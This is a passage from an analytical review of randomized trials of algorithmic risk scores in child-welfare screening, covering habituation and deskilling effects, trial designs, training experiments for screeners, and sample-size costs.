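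Other results suggest that teams chose better with the score. Investigators, who normally didn't know the score, found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen it, compared with 6 percent when it hadn't. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team hadn't seen the score and 0.1 above when it had. That difference is uncertain because few children had a score of 20, but it is the closest these field studies come to evidence of appropriate reliance. Teams that saw the score still closed many of the highest-scoring reports, but they seem to have picked safer ones to close.

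Supervisors in Northampton County did shift their decisions towards the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records and decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later maltreatment referrals. Fewer referrals are a good sign, but children in foster care may also be reported less because they no longer live at home.

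The two trials make it hard to judge workers by how often they agree with a score, because outcomes improved both in Northampton, where decisions about the highest-risk children moved towards the score, and in Colorado, where those decisions didn't. The workers in the two trials had different jobs, and a supervisor overseeing cases may have good reason to use a score differently from a hotline team that has just heard a new allegation.

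### What a shrinking effect could mean

Both trials randomized access to a score, so they measure the effect of being able to see one. Workers could use the score well on the first day and never improve, and the average benefit would still be large. To detect learning, researchers have to examine how the effect changes over time, and even then the result is easy to misread.

*Better Together?* divided the children into four equal groups by the date of their first report in the trial. The reduction in harm was similar in the first three groups but disappeared in the last, probably because little time was left to observe hospital visits. The researchers consider the steady effect consistent with a lack of learning, but their estimates for each group are imprecise.

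A steady effect could also result from two kinds of learning that cancel out. The same pool of workers handled families with and without a score. If they got better at using the score, the difference between the two sets of families would grow. If seeing scores also taught them what to look for in a family's history, they would make better decisions even without a score, and the difference would shrink. In interviews, workers did not describe consciously changing how they handled families without a score, but people can pick up such habits without noticing.

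The same problem makes the results from Haim and Vaithianathan, who helped to build the AFST, hard to interpret. They studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report modest effects that faded over time, even though workers consulted the score more. They suggest that workers had either learned from the score or begun to disregard it, or that it had become less accurate.

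Suppose morning teams at first investigate 30 percent of low-scoring reports and afternoon teams 40 percent, but a year later their rates are the same. If both investigate 30 percent, workers may have applied what they learned in the morning to their afternoon decisions. If both investigate 40 percent, the morning teams have probably stopped paying attention to the score. The researchers' data include a score for every report, even when the team couldn't see it, so this could be checked for the period after the tool's launch. Workers joined these meetings only several times a month, and Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that they could have learned much from so little contact.

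The evidence that the score had any effect in this county is also weak. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool's launch. But according to the discussion of limitations, the researchers couldn't make that comparison because unreliable timestamps kept them from separating morning meetings from afternoon ones before the launch. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the reports' average scores were about the same. Without the earlier figures, nobody can tell how much of that gap already existed.

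The paper's results also conflict on which decisions changed. The abstract describes fewer investigations of low-risk reports and no effect on higher-risk ones, but an appendix analysis based on whether the score was available suggests that the investigation rate for high-risk reports rose by about 5 percentage points. The fading effect is therefore little more than an interesting lead to test with better data.

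### The training that staff received

Agencies have given staff some training in using a score, but the published descriptions suggest that it was short and mostly explanatory. Before the AFST's launch, Allegheny County gave its full-time and occasional screeners a three-hour session, which managers also attended. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, it covered what predictive risk modelling is, how the county's model was built and how well it predicted. They mention no practice decisions or feedback.

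Douglas County also required three hours of training. Workers learned that the score came from past child welfare referrals and public benefits records, that it didn't use the current report, and that it didn't dictate a decision. The session didn't cover the technical details. In the recorded meetings, some workers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials, and others didn't know which records the tool used. Usually one person in the room could explain what the scores meant.

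The training in *Better Together?* came closer to practice, because it used examples to teach workers not to decide by the score alone. In one, state law requires an investigation because someone has clearly alleged sexual abuse, though the child has no history and may have a low score. In another, a child has a long history and may have a high score, but the team shouldn't investigate because the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool only summarised a family's history. The paper doesn't report whether workers decided the example cases themselves or received feedback on their answers.

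None of these field evaluations randomized practice or feedback. In Douglas County, Northampton County and the larger Colorado trial, chance determined only who could see a score. The good results in the larger Colorado trial therefore don't show whether the examples helped. The examples may have taught workers to treat the score as one piece of information among several, or workers may have done that anyway. Comparing that trial with Douglas County wouldn't show this either, because the two counties had different models, staff and measures of success.

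The Colorado examples suggest a way to give some feedback without knowing whether a court later removed the child. Where the law requires an investigation or rules one out, a trainer can mark a practice decision right or wrong by the law alone. Practising on such cases could teach workers not to let a score override the law. It would help less with the ambiguous reports that take up most of the teams' time, where the law leaves the decision to the workers' judgement.

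## How should a trial test whether training works and lasts?

A screener who sees a risk score may decide differently on the five-hundredth report than on the first, even if the two reports are identical. By then the screener may trust the score more, ignore it, or know where it tends to be wrong. Because screeners carry habits from one report to the next, a trial of a risk score can't treat each report as a separate test, the way a drug trial can usually treat each patient.

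Few trials examine whether an algorithm's effect changes with repeated use or what remains after the algorithm is taken away. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who used an algorithm more than once, and the median number of decisions per person was 28, but only 51 trials (18.6 percent) examined either question. That count is approximate because an AI tool did the search and the first reading, and Wang corrected its answer on this point 36 times.

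### Four effects of using a score

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, all measured at the same moment, such as a screener's 500th case. Write Y for accuracy at that moment. The first number in brackets shows whether the screener had the score on all earlier cases (1) or on none (0), and the second shows whether the screener has it now. Suppose a trial finds these figures:

| Earlier cases | This case | Accuracy |
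|---|---|---|
| Never had the score | No score | Y(0,0) = 60% |
| Never had the score | Score | Y(0,1) = 64% |
| Always had the score | Score | Y(1,1) = 67% |
| Always had the score | No score | Y(1,0) = 58% |

The effects are differences between these figures:

- *Global effect* (always having the score, compared with never having it): τ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = +7 points
- *Immediate effect* (seeing the score for the first time): δ = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = +4 points
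- *Habituation effect* (having used the score all along, compared with seeing it for the first time): Δ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) = +3 points
- *Skilling effect* (losing the score after long use, compared with never having had it): λ = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = −2 points

The global effect of 7 points is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only this total could not show that 3 of the points came from repeated use. The negative skilling effect means that long use has made screeners slightly worse at deciding alone. If the software fails for a day, accuracy falls by 9 points, from 67 to 58 percent, which is more than the 7 points the tool added.

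In at least one other task, people who had used AI performed worse once it was removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on maths problems, some with an AI assistant. After the researchers removed the assistant, those who had used it solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for those who hadn't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a better-known medical study in which doctors' detection rate for a type of bowel growth, in procedures done without AI, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after their clinics introduced AI. That result is harder to interpret because the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study had only 19 doctors and no randomized group that never used AI.

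Screeners can show a positive habituation effect without having learned when to rely on the score. Suppose that when they first see it, they switch to its recommendation in 20 of 100 cases, 12 times for the better and 8 for the worse, which gives the gain of 4. After long use, they might switch in 35 cases, 21 for the better and 14 for the worse, and gain 7. They would then be deferring more often but be no better at choosing when to. Or they might switch in 21 cases, 14 for the better and 7 for the worse, and gain the same 7 mostly by choosing better when to defer. A trial therefore has to record how often screeners follow the score as well as how accurate they are.

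### Showing the score on random cases

The cheapest design shows each decision-maker the score on a random half of cases and hides it on the rest. The trial needs few decision-makers because each one's decisions with the score are compared with their own decisions without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which a single judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a pretrial risk score only for even-numbered cases.

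This design can give a biased answer, as Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, explain. It assumes that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the decision in another. But someone who sees a score only half of the time may never make it part of their routine. Raji and Liu model this by letting the chance that a person gives way to the score, when the two disagree, depend on past exposure:

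chance of giving way = b + a × share of past cases with the score

Suppose b is 0.3 and a is 0.4. A screener who sees the score on half of the reports then defers to it 50 percent of the time, and one who sees it on every report defers 70 percent of the time. If following the score on every report would raise the investigation rate by 25 points, the case-by-case trial would show a rise of 12.5 points. When the agency later gives everyone the score on every report, the rate would rise by 17.5 points.

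A trial that hides half of the warnings can also overstate the effect of showing them all, because screeners with little time may follow high-risk warnings less often when they see more of them.

Learning creates a similar problem. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people gradually learn which recommendations to accept. If this learning would eventually add 10 points of accuracy under constant use, a long trial that shows the score on half of the cases would measure a gain of only 5 points.

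Nobody knows how large these errors are in practice, since both papers assume the patterns of behaviour instead of observing them. The Dane County researchers did test for spillover between cases. In 1,891 cases heard on 274 dates, they found no sign that the judge's decisions depended on how many scores the judge had seen on the previous hearing date. Raji and Liu object that this test would miss a habit formed over months, because the judge's average exposure to scores stayed near one half throughout. *Better Together?* reports a similar check in Colorado, based on the share of other families whose scores the teams could see that day. It found no significant spillover, but the estimates were imprecise, and a check within single days would also miss a slow change in habits.

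### Staggered starts and stops

The remedy is to randomize people instead of cases, and to vary when they gain or lose the score. Wang and Baiocchi call their version a "stepped double wedge". With three periods, it needs six groups:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | score | score | score |
| Never | none | none | none |
| Starts in month 2 | none | score | score |
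| Starts in month 3 | none | none | score |
| Stops in month 2 | score | none | none |
| Stops in month 3 | score | score | none |

In month 3, comparing "always" with "never" gives the global effect. Comparing the people who have just started with "never" gives the immediate effect, and comparing "always" with the people who have just started gives habituation. Comparing the people who have just stopped with "never" gives the skilling effect. Because every comparison falls in the same month, a seasonal change in the reports can't be mistaken for learning. But Wang and Baiocchi treat each period as one decision. An agency that used whole months would have to look at the first few reports after each switch, or the "immediate" effect would include some habituation.

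The trial also has to record the scores that people don't see. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda, a clinic operator, gave an AI aid to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in a hidden "shadow mode" that logged what it would have displayed.

A staggered trial needs many decision-makers, because the groups that switch in month 2 contribute nothing to the month 3 comparisons and differences between people add noise that a case-by-case trial avoids. In simulations where people came to defer more with use, Wang and Baiocchi found that the staggered design estimated the global effect more accurately only with about 175 decision-makers when past exposure mattered a lot, 833 when it mattered half as much, and 3,678 when it mattered a quarter as much. Cheng and Chouldechova counted only 76 screeners in Allegheny County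 over three years. One county could not run this design well. A case-by-case trial there might come closer to the true global effect despite its bias, but it couldn't measure the other three effects without strong assumptions.

### Training is a separate treatment

All four effects compare having a score with not having one. The effect of training compares trained and untrained people who have the same access to the score:

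training effect = accuracy of trained screeners with the score − accuracy of untrained screeners with the score

The two kinds of effect are easy to confuse because people also learn by using the score. Untrained screeners in the earlier example start at 64 percent and reach 67 percent through use alone. If trained screeners reach 67 percent on their first day and stay there, the training effect falls from 3 points to zero because the untrained screeners catch up. If trained screeners instead start at 70 percent and slip to 67, the later training effect is also zero, but this time because the lesson has worn off. A trial must test both groups on the first day and again later to tell these cases apart.

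An agency might want the training in either case, since it would improve decisions about families in the early months. Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training sessions when a tool does harm at first and helps later, so that people get through the harmful period before they decide real cases. When a tool's benefit shrinks with use, they suggest regular refresher sessions. Both proposals are sensible, but a trial would have to randomize the training itself to show whether it works, because estimating the four effects wouldn't show that.

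### Four groups of working screeners

The existing experiment by Kawakami and colleagues used novices, so the next trial should recruit people who screen reports for a living. The best places to run it are agencies about to introduce a score, where nobody has habits with it yet. Everyone would get the agency's usual introduction to the tool, and the researchers would then assign each screener at random to one of four groups:

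- *No practice.* Screeners spend the same amount of time on an unrelated part of hotline work.
- *Practice alone.* Screeners decide 40 old reports with the score in view and write a reason for each decision.
- *Practice with outcome feedback.* Screeners do the same and then learn what happened to each family.
- *Practice with feedback on reasons.* Screeners do the same, and a reviewer comments on whether they used relevant information that the score lacks.

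Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Practice alone, against no practice | Deciding and explaining old cases with the score |
| Outcome feedback, against practice alone | Learning the outcomes |
| Feedback on reasons, against practice alone | Hearing comments on one's reasoning |
| Feedback on reasons, against outcome feedback | The better use of a trainer's effort |

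The trial needs a no-practice group because practice without feedback could do harm, which would make feedback look better than it is. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, empathy fell by 9.6 percent among novices who practised without feedback. It rose by 5.4 percent among those who received feedback, but that rise could be chance. Nearly two thirds of the gap between the groups therefore came from the decline in the group without feedback. A no-practice group is needed to tell whether practice caused that decline.

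The three practising groups must differ only in the feedback, so all of them should write reasons and practise on the same reports. These would have to be reports that the county investigated, so that outcomes exist. The test can include reports closed without investigation, and the group with feedback on reasons could later practise on them too. The reviewers' marking guide should come from the kind of design sessions with workers that Kawakami and colleagues planned in 2022.

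### New reports, no feedback and some wrong scores

After training, every screener would decide the same 50 new reports without feedback, because feedback during the test would also train the groups that were supposed to go without it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) is a small precedent. Participants made six decisions under different forms of AI advice, then two more that measured the effect. They were never told whether they were right, because professionals often don't find out.

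Screeners would assess the first 10 reports without a score, so that the trial could distinguish improvement in reading reports from improvement in using the score. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, gives another reason to include reports without scores. People who chose to use AI did better with it than they later did alone, so their assisted performance was a poor guide to their own skill.

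The other 40 reports would come with a score, and six of the scores would be wrong. The researchers would create the errors by altering the input data, such as a family's referral history. Some errors should make the score too high, since Allegheny's screeners showed no clear sign of correcting inflated scores. Some should also be of a kind that the screeners did not see during practice, to test whether the training carries over to new kinds of error. The false scores should be used only in simulated cases, never in live reports.

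A screener who ignores every score will never fall for a wrong one, so the results need careful reading. Suppose a panel of experienced workers from another county has read each full file, without the score and with no time limit, and agreed on the best decision. Different screeners see the same report with no score, a correct score or a wrong one. The share of decisions that match the panel's might look like this:

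| | No score | Correct score | Wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70% | 80% | 55% |
| Trained, now ignores scores | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Trained, now checks scores | 70% | 80% | 66% |

The screener who ignores the scores does best when they are wrong but gives up the 10 points that correct scores add. The screener who checks them keeps that benefit and loses much less to the errors. The planted errors are a more reliable test than the panel's decisions because the researchers know exactly which data they changed. Reviewers who don't know which group a screener belonged to should also grade the written reasons.

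A screener who notices a wrong score may become suspicious of the other scores and respond differently for the rest of the test. Placing wrong scores late means this affects fewer cases, and using the same order for every group keeps the comparison fair.

The researchers should publish their main measure, test dates and rules for excluding people before the trial begins. Four groups make six pairs, and comparing every pair on eight measures of reliance would take 48 tests. Even if training did nothing, we would expect two or three of those tests to cross the usual threshold for significance by chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, had one main measure, whether the final decision was correct, and its registered plan also counted how often people followed or overrode right and wrong advice. For the screener trial, the main measure could be agreement with the panel on the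 40 reports with scores, followed by agreement on only the reports with wrong scores.

### What it would cost

The number of screeners depends mostly on how much they differ from one another. Suppose their underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. Chance adds about 7.4 points when each person decides 40 reports, for a total of roughly 11. The usual formula for comparing two groups is:

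screeners per group = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Here z₁ reflects how strict the test is and z₂ how likely the trial is to detect a real difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference, with a threshold strict enough for the three comparisons that involve practice alone or no practice, the trial needs about 100 participants per group, or 400 in all. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback may well need that larger sample, because both kinds could help, leaving a smaller difference between them.

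Longer tests would reduce the number of screeners needed, but only up to a point. With 100 scored reports each, the trial would still need about 72 screeners per group, and with unlimited reports it would need about 54. The six wrong scores provide a less precise measure, so 100 screeners per group could reveal a difference of about 10 points on those, but not a difference of 5. At five minutes a report, each round of testing would take about 1,700 hours of screeners' time.

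Trained screeners may share the lessons with untrained colleagues, which would make the training appear less effective. Researchers can avoid this by assigning everyone in an office to the same group, but the trial then needs more people because screeners in the same office tend to resemble each other. With 10 screeners per office and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, each group would need about 145 people instead of 100.

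No single county has that many screeners. A trial with all 76 of Allegheny's could have reliably detected only differences of at least 11 or 12 points. Several agencies would have to join, or the researchers would have to drop a group. The outcome-feedback group is the easiest to drop, since Green and Chen's results give little reason to expect much from that feedback.

A trial can also need fewer participants if it randomizes each of them repeatedly. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) needed only 25 students, because each could receive different activities over five weeks. This method works well for effects that pass quickly, such as how useful a student finds this week's exercise, but poorly for lasting lessons, because a screener who learned something from feedback in week one still knows it when practicing without feedback in week two.

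### The retest

The researchers would test everyone again on new reports, perhaps after three months and after a year, because a test on the afternoon of the course can't show whether the training lasts. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) summarises research on training people to judge claims. The effects of corrections and similar training faded within weeks or months where researchers checked how long they lasted. But rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, taught in school lessons or by podcast, still helped a year later.

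The untrained group must wait until after the last retest to be trained, because otherwise there would be no untrained group left for comparison. Everyone would use the score at work in the meantime, so the retest would measure what training adds to ordinary experience. Some screeners will leave during the trial. If a fifth do, each group must start with 125 people to finish with 100. The researchers should also check whether one group lost more people than another.

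Decisions on test reports can't show that children are safer, but measuring safety directly would take an enormous trial. Even with 4,681 children, the Colorado trial could not quite establish its drop in injury admissions. If training added a benefit a quarter as large, a trial would need about 16 times as many children, or 75,000, to measure it equally well. Randomizing screeners or offices instead of families would raise the number further. Participating agencies could still link the trial to hospital records from the start, so that its results can be pooled with those of later trials.
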